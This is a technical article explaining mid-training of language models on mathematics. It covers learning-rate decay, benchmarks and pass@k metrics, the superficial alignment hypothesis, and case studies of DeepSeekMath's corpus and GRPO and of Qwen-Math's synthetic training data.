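# Mid-training on mathematics and the boundary between pretraining and post-training

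## Training stages, measures and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Mid-training is the stage in building a large language model between pretraining, in which the model learns from trillions of words of general text, and post-training, which turns the result into an assistant that answers requests. Developers use it to raise the share of chosen material in the training data, very often mathematics. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. In reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model generates answers to problems and a program rewards the correct ones, the same recipe greatly improves one model's mathematics but barely improves another's. Much of the research interest in mid-training comes from trying to explain this difference.

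*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two checkpoints (model states saved during training) of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, and both then went through the same reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. One checkpoint reached 8.5% in its best run, while the other reached 55%.

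Models from different developers also gain different amounts from reinforcement learning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to ten open base models, which are models that have had no post-training. Two of them trained on the same easy problems and were scored on six mathematics tests. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model from Meta, rose from an average of 10.6% to 22.0%, while DeepSeek-Math-7B, which its developer had already trained on a large body of mathematical web text, rose from 11.3% to 29.2%. The comparison is a little loose because the two models had different prompts. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B improved to about 60% on the number puzzle Countdown, while Llama-3.2-3B levelled off at 30%.

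The suspected cause is the text each model was trained on late in its training. Mao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. On early pretraining checkpoints, it did little even when it rewarded correct answers. It worked on later pretraining checkpoints, and on mid-training checkpoints some runs made large gains even with rewards assigned at random. The first mid-training checkpoint had been trained on only 5 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words) than the last pretraining checkpoint, an increase of about 0.13% over 3,896 billion. The suspicion is harder to test for Llama and Qwen, because their developers disclose little about the training text and the two families differ in many other ways.

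### The stages in order

Pretraining has a simple objective. The model reads a stretch of text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token; training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $x_t$ for the token that actually came next. The text is mostly web pages, with books, papers and code, and it now runs to 15 trillion tokens or more.

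Mid-training usually keeps this loss and changes the text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical mixture as high-quality general text combined with mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and some instruction data. Developers keep part of the old mixture so that the model does not lose its general abilities. For Llama 3, for instance, new datasets had a weight of 30% and the default pretraining mixture had 70%. The number of tokens varies widely. According to IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power*, the experiments in *PRISM* (2026), an IBM study of seven base models from four families, used about 27 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues used 20 billion for each of their smaller tests and 200 billion for the main stage of their final models. The last stage of pretraining in the *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report*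 (2025), which does similar work under another name, used 4 trillion.

A workable definition of mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training that usually keeps next-token prediction but shifts the data towards chosen skills. Other definitions exist, and the boundary with continued pretraining is particularly unclear. *Notes on Midtraining* (Wolfe, 2026) distinguishes continued pretraining, which commonly specialises an existing model, often another organisation's, from mid-training, which is a planned stage of the original pipeline. By that usage, OctoThinker would be continued pretraining because it started from Meta's Llama, though Wang and colleagues call it mid-training. The label "base model" is used for both mid-trained and purely pretrained models, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

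Next, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with the responses it should give. The loss is again next-token prediction, usually computed only on the response. Datasets range from under a million tokens to several billion. *MiniCPM* (2024) reports using about 6 billion for a small Chinese model.

Reinforcement learning drops the model answer altogether. In the version with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer supplies problems and a checking program, and the model supplies the text. Many of the experiments on mathematics use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one problem, gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 if correct and 0 if not, and scores each against its group:

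$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The update makes answers with a positive score more likely and the rest less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it scores about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem gives no signal in that round. Zeng and colleagues used roughly 8,000 problems, in batches of 1,024, with eight answers per problem. At around 1,000 tokens an answer, a hundred such rounds use just under a billion tokens, all generated by the model being trained.

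### Learning-rate decay

A little text near the end of training can matter so much partly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers raise the rate over a short warm-up, then hold it constant or lower it slowly, and finally bring it down towards zero in a phase called decay, or annealing. While the rate is high, the parameters keep jumping about near a good solution; as it falls, they settle and the loss drops quickly. During Nanbeige4-3B's training, the rate stayed at 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ for 18.9 trillion tokens and then fell by a factor of 300 over the last 4 trillion.

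Two effects decide how much a given piece of text counts in the finished model, and they pull in opposite directions. Most language models train with AdamW, an optimizer that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step (weight decay). If $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$, $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay and $N$ the last step, then the update made at step $i$ enters the final parameters with the weight

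$$w_i = \eta_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{N} (1 - \eta_j \lambda).$$

The product is the part of the update that survives all later shrinking, and it favours recent text. At a constant rate of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ and a common weight decay of 0.1, an update loses about 63% of its weight over the next 22,000 steps. But the factor $\eta_i$ in front works against text that arrives at the very end, when the rate is close to zero and nothing moves the parameters much. So the best position should be late without being last. (This is only a sketch, because it ignores how one update changes the ones after it.)

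*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured the loss of finished models on each batch they had been trained on. When the learning rate had fallen in steps, the loss could be lowest on batches from well before the end of training. The same analysis offers an explanation for why annealing Llama-3 405B on a mathematics test's training questions, as Meta did, did not improve the model's score on the test's validation questions.

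The decay does little without a change of data. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a very small model reached essentially the same loss after a trillion tokens under three differently shaped schedules. Its developers also tried raising the share of curated text over the last 10% of training. Under a cosine schedule, whose rate is already low by then, the model scored slightly worse than it did without this increase. They conjecture that the learning rate was too low for the model to adapt. The experiment covered only one small model, but the result is what the formula would suggest. MiniCPM avoided the problem by holding its rate constant for about a trillion tokens and introducing the better data as the decay began.

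*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that a model tolerates fewer repetitions of the same data when learning-rate decay starts earlier, possibly because it fits samples more closely at a low learning rate and memorises their details. If that explanation is right, contamination (test questions or answers in the training data) probably does more damage in mid-training mixtures, which contain many mathematics questions, than in the bulk of pretraining.

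### Benchmarks and measures

Three tests recur in this research. GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH has 12,500 high-school competition problems at five levels of difficulty, and many papers report results only on a 500-problem subset, MATH500. AIME is a yearly American competition with two exams of 15 problems, and the answer to each problem is a whole number from 0 to 999.

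GSM8K and MATH no longer distinguish between leading models. By early 2025, the open model Qwen-2.5-32B scored 95.9% on GSM8K after Zeng and colleagues trained it briefly. IBM Research reported in 2026 that Nemotron-H-8B, a model small enough for a single graphics card, reached 83.0% on MATH500 after mid-training and reinforcement learning. The tests are still useful for comparing a small model before and after a change.

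The plainest score takes one answer per question. Two others take many. pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.05$, pass@1 is 5% and pass@128 is 99.9%. The maj@k measure is accuracy when the most common of the $k$ answers counts as the model's answer, and the same model may do badly on it. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, then 128 samples will contain that answer about 26 times and the right one about 6 times, so the wrong answer wins the vote.

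Models with the same average pass@1 can be very different. If one model solves every question with probability 0.05 and another always solves 5% of the questions and never the rest, both score 5% at $k = 1$, but at $k = 128$ the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 5%. This difference matters a great deal for reinforcement learning. With eight answers per problem, a model that solves a problem with probability $p = 0.05$ gets at least one correct answer, and therefore something to learn from, in about 34% of such sets of eight. At $p = 0.001$, this falls to 0.8%.

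Researchers also use pass@k to ask whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes a model's good answers more frequent. If it only does the latter, the trained model's advantage should vanish as $k$ grows. For Mistral-Small-24B, Zeng and colleagues still found a gap of 13 to 30 points up to $k = 128$ on two sets of competition problems. Results at large $k$ need some care, though, because 128 random guesses per question would include the right answer for 12% of AIME questions.

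The supply of correct samples cannot fully explain the puzzle. Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2's last pretraining checkpoint and first mid-training checkpoint on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each source of answers. The pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average from answers it had written itself, and the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5 from the same answers. When the mid-training checkpoint had written the answers, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. The mid-training checkpoint started higher (13.5% against 2.5%), and single runs varied widely, but both checkpoints had the same material to learn from, so the difference must lie in the models themselves.

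### Mathematical training before 2024

Developers trained models on extra mathematics well before anyone used the term mid-training. In 2022 Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google built Minerva by continuing the pretraining of PaLM, a general model with up to 540 billion parameters, on a corpus of scientific papers and mathematical web pages with about 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. The largest version scored 33.6% on MATH with a single answer and 50.3% by majority vote, against 8.8% for PaLM. Google released neither the model nor the data. In 2023 Azerbayev and colleagues published an open counterpart, Llemma, which they built by training Meta's Code Llama on a 55-billion-token corpus of papers, mathematical web pages and code. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version for 200 billion tokens and the 34-billion version for 50 billion. Both teams tested their models mainly by giving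 them a few worked examples in the prompt, without first applying reinforcement learning. They showed that adding mathematical text late in pretraining improves a base model, but did not determine how it affects later training stages.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, researchers were already asking how much each training stage contributes to a model's abilities. That year, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, roughly what is now called post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The hypothesis led to a testable prediction that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model well.

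"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The most controlled comparison was with Alpaca 65B, which had the same starting model but 52,000 fine-tuning examples. The workers tended to prefer LIMA.

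LIMA is good evidence that a small set of examples can greatly improve a model's chat responses. It is much weaker evidence about mathematics, because the study measured which responses people preferred, on prompts from Reddit and from the researchers themselves, and did not test mathematical accuracy. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) did test it, and found that 1,000 GSM8K-style examples greatly outperformed 1,000 LIMA-style examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* also criticises the hypothesis for lacking a precise definition.

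The hypothesis also assumes that training has two stages, which Zhou and colleagues describe as unsupervised pretraining on raw text, followed by instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Mid-training uses the objective of the first stage but often includes some of the content of the second. *MiniCPM* mixes high-quality SFT data into the decay stage of pretraining and then uses similar data again in a separate SFT stage, so the same kind of example appears in both pretraining and post-training.

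In mathematics, whether the evidence supports the superficial alignment hypothesis can depend on whether mid-training counts as pretraining or post-training. IBM Research reports that Granite-3.3-8B scored 16.9% on MATH500 as a base model, 75.5% after mid-training and 79.5% after reinforcement learning. Post-training therefore added 4 percentage points if mid-training counts as pretraining, which is about what the hypothesis would predict, but 62.6 points if mid-training counts as post-training.

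## DeepSeekMath: web mathematics first, reinforcement learning second

DeepSeekMath is a 7-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2024, and the one that gained more than Llama in Zeng and colleagues' comparison. Like the Minerva and Llemma teams, Shao, Wang and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath*, 2024) continued pretraining an existing model on mathematical text. They called this stage "math pre-training", but by the definition used here it is mid-training. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and published scores after each stage, which show roughly what each one contributed.

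### Building the corpus

The raw material was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, almost none of which are about mathematics. To find the ones that are, Shao and colleagues started with examples from OpenWebMath, an open dataset of 13.6 billion tokens by DeepSeek's count. According to *OpenWebMath* (2023), the dataset consists of forum questions and answers, educational documents, blogs and similar pages, and its developers took particular care to extract the LaTeX formulas.

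They trained a fastText classifier on 500,000 pages from this seed as positive examples and 500,000 pages from Common Crawl as negative ones. fastText is a simple model that averages learned vectors for the words and short word sequences on a page and computes a score from the average. It is crude compared with a language model, but it needs so little compute that they could run it over the 40 billion pages left after removing duplicates. They ranked the pages by score and trained models on the top 40, 80, 120 and 160 billion tokens to choose a cut-off. In the first round they kept the top 40 billion.

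That round missed many mathematical pages because the seed was not varied enough. Retraining the classifier on the pages it had found would mostly have turned up similar ones, so Shao and colleagues grouped Common Crawl by website instead. They treated a site as mathematical if the classifier had already selected more than 10% of its pages. People then marked which sections of these sites held mathematics, such as the question pages on the forum MathOverflow. Any page in those sections that the classifier had missed went into the seed for the next round.

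After four rounds, DeepSeekMath had collected 35.5 million pages, about one in every 1,100 searched, containing 120 billion tokens. Collection stopped there because the third round had already found nearly 98% of what the fourth did.

DeepSeekMath also removed any passage that shared ten consecutive words with a question or answer in GSM8K, MATH or several Chinese tests. For test items of three to nine words, it looked for exact matches. This filter catches copies but would miss reworded or translated questions, so some contamination may remain.

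### The main training run

The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The new corpus made up 56% of them, GitHub code 20%, papers from the preprint server arXiv 10%, general English and Chinese web text 10%, and AlgebraicStack, a collection of mathematical code, 4%. The corpus's share was 280 billion tokens, so the model went through it about 2.3 times. Unlike many later mixtures, this one had no separate set of instruction data.

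DeepSeekMath started from a code model, DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5, which DeepSeek had made by training a general 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) reports that 70% of those tokens were source code and 7% were natural language related to mathematics. That 7% is about 140 billion tokens, more than the whole DeepSeekMath corpus, so the model had been trained on plenty of mathematical text before its mathematical stage began.

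Shao and colleagues started from a checkpoint of the code model saved right before its learning-rate decay, rather than from the finished model. They therefore began training on mathematical text while the rate was still high, and decayed it at the end of that stage. The measured effect of the mathematical stage depends on which version of the code model is the baseline. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the checkpoint before decay scored 42.9%, the finished code model 49.1% and DeepSeekMath-Base, the result of the mathematical stage, 54.9%. Mathematics seems to have helped with general knowledge, with a gain of 12 points over the checkpoint and about 6 over the finished code model. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, DeepSeekMath-Base scored 52.6%, the same as the checkpoint and 7.8 points below the finished code model.

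### Comparing corpora at 1.3 billion parameters

To test the corpus, Shao and colleagues trained a general model with 1.3 billion parameters separately on each of four mathematical datasets. Each run used 150 billion tokens, so the number of passes over a dataset is 150 billion divided by its size in tokens. CMATH is a Chinese test of elementary-school mathematics.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Passes | GSM8K | MATH | CMATH |
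|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematical training | – | – | 2.9% | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| MathPile | 8.9B | 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6B | 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% | 16.8% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9B | 3 | 14.3% | 11.2% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeekMath corpus | 120.2B | 1.2 | 23.8% | 13.6% | 41.5% |

The new corpus did best on all three tests. Much of its lead on CMATH probably comes from its Chinese pages, since the other datasets are mostly English. The comparison doesn't separate quality from size, though, because the models trained on smaller datasets spent much of their training on text they had already seen. Shao and colleagues partly address this by showing that after 50 billion tokens, about one pass through Proof-Pile-2, the model trained on their corpus was already ahead of the one trained on Proof-Pile-2. This is decent evidence that the new corpus's average page was better, at least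 for tests of this kind.

### Code before mathematics

In a second set of experiments, Shao and colleagues tested whether training on code helps with mathematics. They used an earlier, 89-billion-token version of their corpus, so the numbers differ slightly from those above. They trained one 1.3-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion of mathematics, and replaced the code with general text for a control model. The model trained on code first scored 21.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MATH, and the control scored 19.1% and 14.4%.

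Shao and colleagues conclude that code training improves mathematical reasoning, but the effect on written solutions is small. On GSM8K, the gap is about 37 of 1,319 test questions, based on a single run of each model. When the models solved problems by writing Python programs, the code-trained model had a clearer advantage, scoring 17.4% against 14.3% on GSM8K and 9.4% against 6.7% on MATH. But its MATH score with Python had been slightly higher, at 10.0%, before it was trained on mathematics.

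The model also lost much of its programming ability, with its MBPP score falling from 40.0% after the code stage to 17.0% after the mathematics stage. Mixing the same code and mathematics in one stage kept the MBPP score at 39.4% and gave the best results on problems solved with Python, but the scores for written solutions dropped to 17.6% on GSM8K and 12.1% on MATH. Shao and colleagues suspect that a model of this size is too small to learn both at once. For their 7-billion-parameter model, they compromised by training a code model mainly on mathematics while keeping some code in the data.

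### arXiv papers

The weakest dataset in the table, MathPile, consists mostly of arXiv papers. Papers were a standard part of mathematical training data at the time, and Minerva's corpus contained many of them. Shao and colleagues therefore trained on papers alone, using two datasets that different teams had cleaned in different ways. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on GSM8K and MATH barely changed. The 7-billion-parameter code model got worse after 40 billion tokens. Its GSM8K score fell from 29.0% to 23.6% with MathPile and 28.1% with the other dataset, and its MATH score fell from 12.5% to 11.5% and 11.1%, respectively. It also got worse at writing formal proofs, a task where research papers might have been expected to help.

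Shao and colleagues ask readers to take this finding "with a grain of salt" because they had not tested arXiv papers combined with other data, on larger models, or on tasks such as turning formal theorems into ordinary language. The lack of tests with other data matters most in practice, since hardly anyone trains on papers alone, and their own main mixture was 10% arXiv text. The result still shows that mathematical content alone isn't enough. A plausible reason, which the experiments did not check, is that research papers seldom work through problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, whereas forums and teaching pages routinely do.

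### Scores at each stage

After the mathematical stage, supervised fine-tuning produced DeepSeekMath-Instruct, and reinforcement learning then produced DeepSeekMath-RL. All scores below are for solutions written out in words (chain of thought), without tools.

| Model | Prompt | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5 | Worked examples | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base | Worked examples | 64.2% | 36.2% |
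| DeepSeekMath-Instruct | Instruction only | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-RL | Instruction only | 88.2% | 51.7% |

The mathematical stage added 23.7 points on MATH, fine-tuning added 10.6 and reinforcement learning added 4.9. On GSM8K the gains were 35.2, 18.7 and 5.3 points. The largest gain on both benchmarks therefore came before post-training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together still added 15.5 points on MATH, much more than the 4 points that reinforcement learning added to Granite after its mid-training.

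The code model's scores come from the arXiv experiment, where Shao and colleagues do not state whether they tested the finished model or the checkpoint before decay. They probably tested the finished model, because they mark the checkpoint before decay with a dagger when they report general tests, and these scores have no dagger. The checkpoint before decay, which entered the mathematical stage, may then have scored lower. That would make the gain larger than 23.7 points, with part of it due to the decay.

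Shao and colleagues gave the two base models a few worked examples in the prompt, while DeepSeek's model card recommends giving the other two a plain instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The gain from Base to Instruct therefore includes any effect of the changed prompt. That effect is probably small for the later models, since Shao and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath does about equally well with and without examples.

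Whether a model answers in words or in code makes a bigger difference. *DeepSeek-Coder* reports that the finished code model scored 24.7% on MATH when it wrote programs, twice its score in words. DeepSeekMath-Base scored 31.4% with programs, so by that measure the mathematical stage added only about 7 points, although the two teams' test set-ups may not match exactly. Some of the 23.7-point gain may therefore have come from learning to do in words what the code model could already do in Python.

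The fine-tuning set had 776,000 examples in English and Chinese, with solutions written in words, as programs, or as a mixture of both. The model trained for 500 steps on batches of 256 sequences, each with at most about 4,000 tokens. That is at most about half a billion tokens, a thousandth of the number in the mathematical stage, but the gain on MATH was nearly half as large. The fine-tuning data was much closer to the test problems, however, because it included problems from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH.

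For reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, all of them already in the fine-tuning set. The gains extended a little beyond those two benchmarks. The score on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, rose from 84.6% to 88.8% even though the reinforcement learning data included no Chinese questions.

### How GRPO works

Before DeepSeekMath, the usual reinforcement learning method for language models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to predict how much reward an answer will get. An answer counts as good if its reward is higher than predicted. The second network takes a lot of memory, and its predictions are hard to learn because the reward usually comes only at the last token. GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced, drops this network and instead compares the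 rewards of different answers to the same question.

Each of the $G$ answers in a group has the normalised advantage $\hat{A}_i$ given earlier, and all tokens of an answer share it. Token $t$ of answer $i$ then contributes

$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t},$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the token, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it sampled the answer. Training maximises the average of $J_{i,t}$, taken first over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group and over the questions.

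Clipping limits how far the model can move on one set of samples. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and an answer has a positive advantage. Once a token in it is 20% more likely than it was at sampling, raising its probability further no longer increases the objective. If the advantage is negative, the same happens with lowering the probability once the token is 20% less likely. Clipping had no effect in DeepSeekMath, because the model made only one update per set of samples, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is exactly 1 at that update.

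The last term, $D_{i,t}$, estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started from. If $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's, then

$$D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1.$$

This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. In the update, it adds $\beta(u - 1)$ to the advantage. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04, so for a token that has become twice as likely as in the reference model, the correction is −0.02. That is tiny compared with typical advantages of around 1, but the correction applies at every token and grows if the model makes sampled tokens much less likely than they were in the reference model.

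Shao and colleagues also show that the updates in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow the same formula, a weighted sum of the directions that make each token more likely. Fine-tuning gives every token a weight of 1 and takes the answers from a dataset. GRPO takes them from the model and uses the weight $\hat{A}_i + \beta(u-1)$, which can be negative. Next-token pretraining also fits the formula, with weight 1 and web text in place of answers. The stages therefore differ mathematically in where the text comes from and how much each token counts, which is one reason the line between them is hard to draw.

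### Groups with no correct answer

Suppose that a checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and that $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct. The advantages then take only two values:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of +3.9 and the others get −0.26. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the strength of the update for a question is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct. This is 0.5 if half the answers are correct and 0.24 if one in 16 is. If none is correct, it is zero, and the question contributes no reward gradient. Only the KL term remains, which pulls the model back towards the reference. The same happens when all the answers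 are correct, though there is then little left to learn.

By the same reasoning as for pass@k, all $G$ answers in a group are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. For 16 samples, this is 0.85 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.03 at $p = 0.2$. The model therefore learns nothing in most rounds from a question it solves one time in a hundred, but nearly always has something to learn from one it solves one time in five. More samples help but take more compute. Even with the 64 answers per question that Shao and colleagues used, the probability that all are wrong at $p = 0.01$ would be 0.53.

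A model's average score tends to understate the problem. If a model that scores 12.5% on MATH, like the code model, had a 12.5% chance on every question, only about 12% of groups of 16 would be all wrong. If it instead solved a quarter of the questions half the time and never solved the rest, 75% would be all wrong. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this for Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, with groups of four, in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. The model initially scored about 25%, so with an equal chance on every question, 32% of groups would give no signal. In the logged run, 69% gave none, and 55% were all wrong.

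They also tested whether this was what held learning back. With groups of four, accuracy rose from 25.5% to only 28.4% over 200 steps. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7%. When they kept groups of four but gave every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, so that uniform groups counted too, it reached 73.8%. These are averages over seven runs each, and the differences are large enough that the missing signal was very probably the main obstacle. A starting score of 25.5% is oddly low for a 2026 model, however, and the model may have had to learn the answer format more than the arithmetic. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) also supports the explanation, reporting a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong questions and relative performance across checkpoints from two versions of GRPO.

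Later methods mostly work around such groups rather than solve the problem. DAPO, one popular variant, filters out questions without a successful answer, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from those questions. Training on mathematical text beforehand can help because it raises $p$ without needing any correct answers from the model. A stage that lifts the MATH score from 12.5% to 36.2% must leave many more questions that the model can learn from during reinforcement learning. Raising $p$ can't be the only way the earlier stage matters, because Mao and colleagues found that two checkpoints learned different amounts from identical answers.

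DeepSeekMath's own training did not follow this calculation exactly, because the rewards came from a learned model rather than a checking program. Shao and colleagues trained this reward model from DeepSeekMath-Base, with labels that ultimately depended on whether answers were correct. It gives graded scores, so 64 wrong answers would usually get 64 slightly different rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales even small differences up to the size of large ones. The update from such a group therefore moves the model towards the wrong answers that the reward model scores highest. The 0/1 case became important a year later with DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO and rule-based rewards. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) credit Junxiao Song, a co-author of both papers, with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. The survey *100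 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists many replications that also reward accuracy, several of which use GRPO.

### Better votes, but no new solutions

To find out what reinforcement learning had changed, Shao and colleagues then sampled many answers per question from DeepSeekMath-Instruct and DeepSeekMath-RL on GSM8K and MATH. Reinforcement learning raised maj@k, the share of questions for which the most common of k answers is correct, but not pass@k, the share for which at least one of k answers is correct.

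Suppose training raises the share of right answers to a question from 30% to 40% and lowers the share of the most common wrong answer from 35% to 25%. With 64 samples, the right answer now usually wins the vote instead of losing it, while pass@64 stays at almost 100%.

Shao and colleagues write that the improvement seems to come from "boosting the correct response from TopK rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". On this reading, the correct answers were already among the model's likely outputs, and reinforcement learning moved them to the top. There was plenty of room for this kind of improvement. DeepSeekMath-RL scores 51.7% on MATH with one answer and 60.9% by majority vote over 64. *DART-Math* (2024) found that with more than 100 samples, the model gets at least one correct answer on 90% of the questions in MATH500.

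This reading fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, at least for the last stage, but the evidence comes from one model and one training recipe. Later studies dispute how widely it holds, and Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model kept its lead at large $k$. Shao and colleagues suspected that their set-up was partly responsible for the result. They had used plain sampling and only questions from the fine-tuning stage, so reinforcement learning reused problems whose solutions the model had already trained on. They proposed trying unfamiliar questions and better search methods.

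## Qwen-Math: synthetic training text and the tests with wrong rewards

Later in 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team took an approach much like DeepSeekMath's, training its general models further on a mathematical corpus of about 700 billion tokens, nearly six times the size of DeepSeek's. It then trained a second generation on over a trillion tokens. These models became the usual starting point for open research on reinforcement learning. In 2025, researchers found that one of them improved almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones, and the reason is still disputed.

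### Two corpora and the loop between them

*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built both corpora. For the first, Qwen Math Corpus v1, they collected mathematical web pages much as DeepSeek had, using a fastText classifier that they retrained as the collection grew and a search based on the URLs of pages already found. They then removed near-duplicates and used a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, to grade the remaining pages for quality. The corpus also contains code snippets, encyclopedia articles and exam questions.

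Unlike DeepSeek, the Qwen team added a large amount of text that a language model had written. They gave pages from the collection to Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a general model that had already been post-trained. It extracted question-and-answer pairs, cleaned them up, and generated new ones. After trying different mixtures on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the team settled on a mixture of 700 billion tokens and used it to train Qwen2-Math in three sizes.

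The team then trained Qwen2-Math with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, and used the largest resulting model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, to write more mathematical text. This text went into Qwen Math Corpus v2, along with more web pages, books and code, and the team trained Qwen2.5-Math on that corpus. Yang and colleagues don't say how much of either corpus is synthetic.

This loop makes it harder to divide credit between training stages. Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct gained part of its skill from reinforcement learning, and its solutions then became pretraining text for the next generation. If Qwen2.5-Math learned a technique from that text, then under the superficial alignment hypothesis the technique would count as learned in pretraining, even though an earlier model may have acquired it in post-training.

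### Scores before and after the mathematical stage

The table shows scores on MATH. Yang and colleagues included four worked examples in the prompt for the models without post-training and none for the Instruct models.

| Model | Latest training | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | General pretraining | 21.7% | 44.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2-Instruct | General post-training | 25.1% | 52.9% | 69.0% |
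| Qwen2-Math | Corpus v1 | 44.4% | 50.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-Instruct | Mathematical post-training | 69.4% | 75.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Corpus v2 | 49.8% | 55.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | Mathematical post-training | 75.8% | 83.6% | 85.9% |

In the first generation, the mathematical stage added 22.7 points to the 1.5B model but only 6.2 to the 7B model, while post-training added about 25 points to each. In DeepSeekMath, by contrast, the mathematical stage added more than post-training. Qwen2-7B had probably learned a lot of mathematics in general pretraining, since it started at 44.2%, well above the 36.2% that DeepSeekMath-Base reached after its mathematical stage. The gains are approximate because the team started from intermediate checkpoints of Qwen2, while the first row gives the scores of the finished models.

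A small rise in the base model's score can understate the effect of the mathematical stage. General post-training lifted Qwen2-7B by 8.7 points, while mathematical post-training lifted Qwen2-Math-7B by 24.7. At 1.5B the two gains were 3.4 and 25.0. The larger gains could come from the mathematical stage, from the post-training itself, which concentrated on mathematics only for the Qwen2-Math models, or from both. Applying the mathematical post-training to a general Qwen2 model would have separated the two effects, but Yang and colleagues report no such run.

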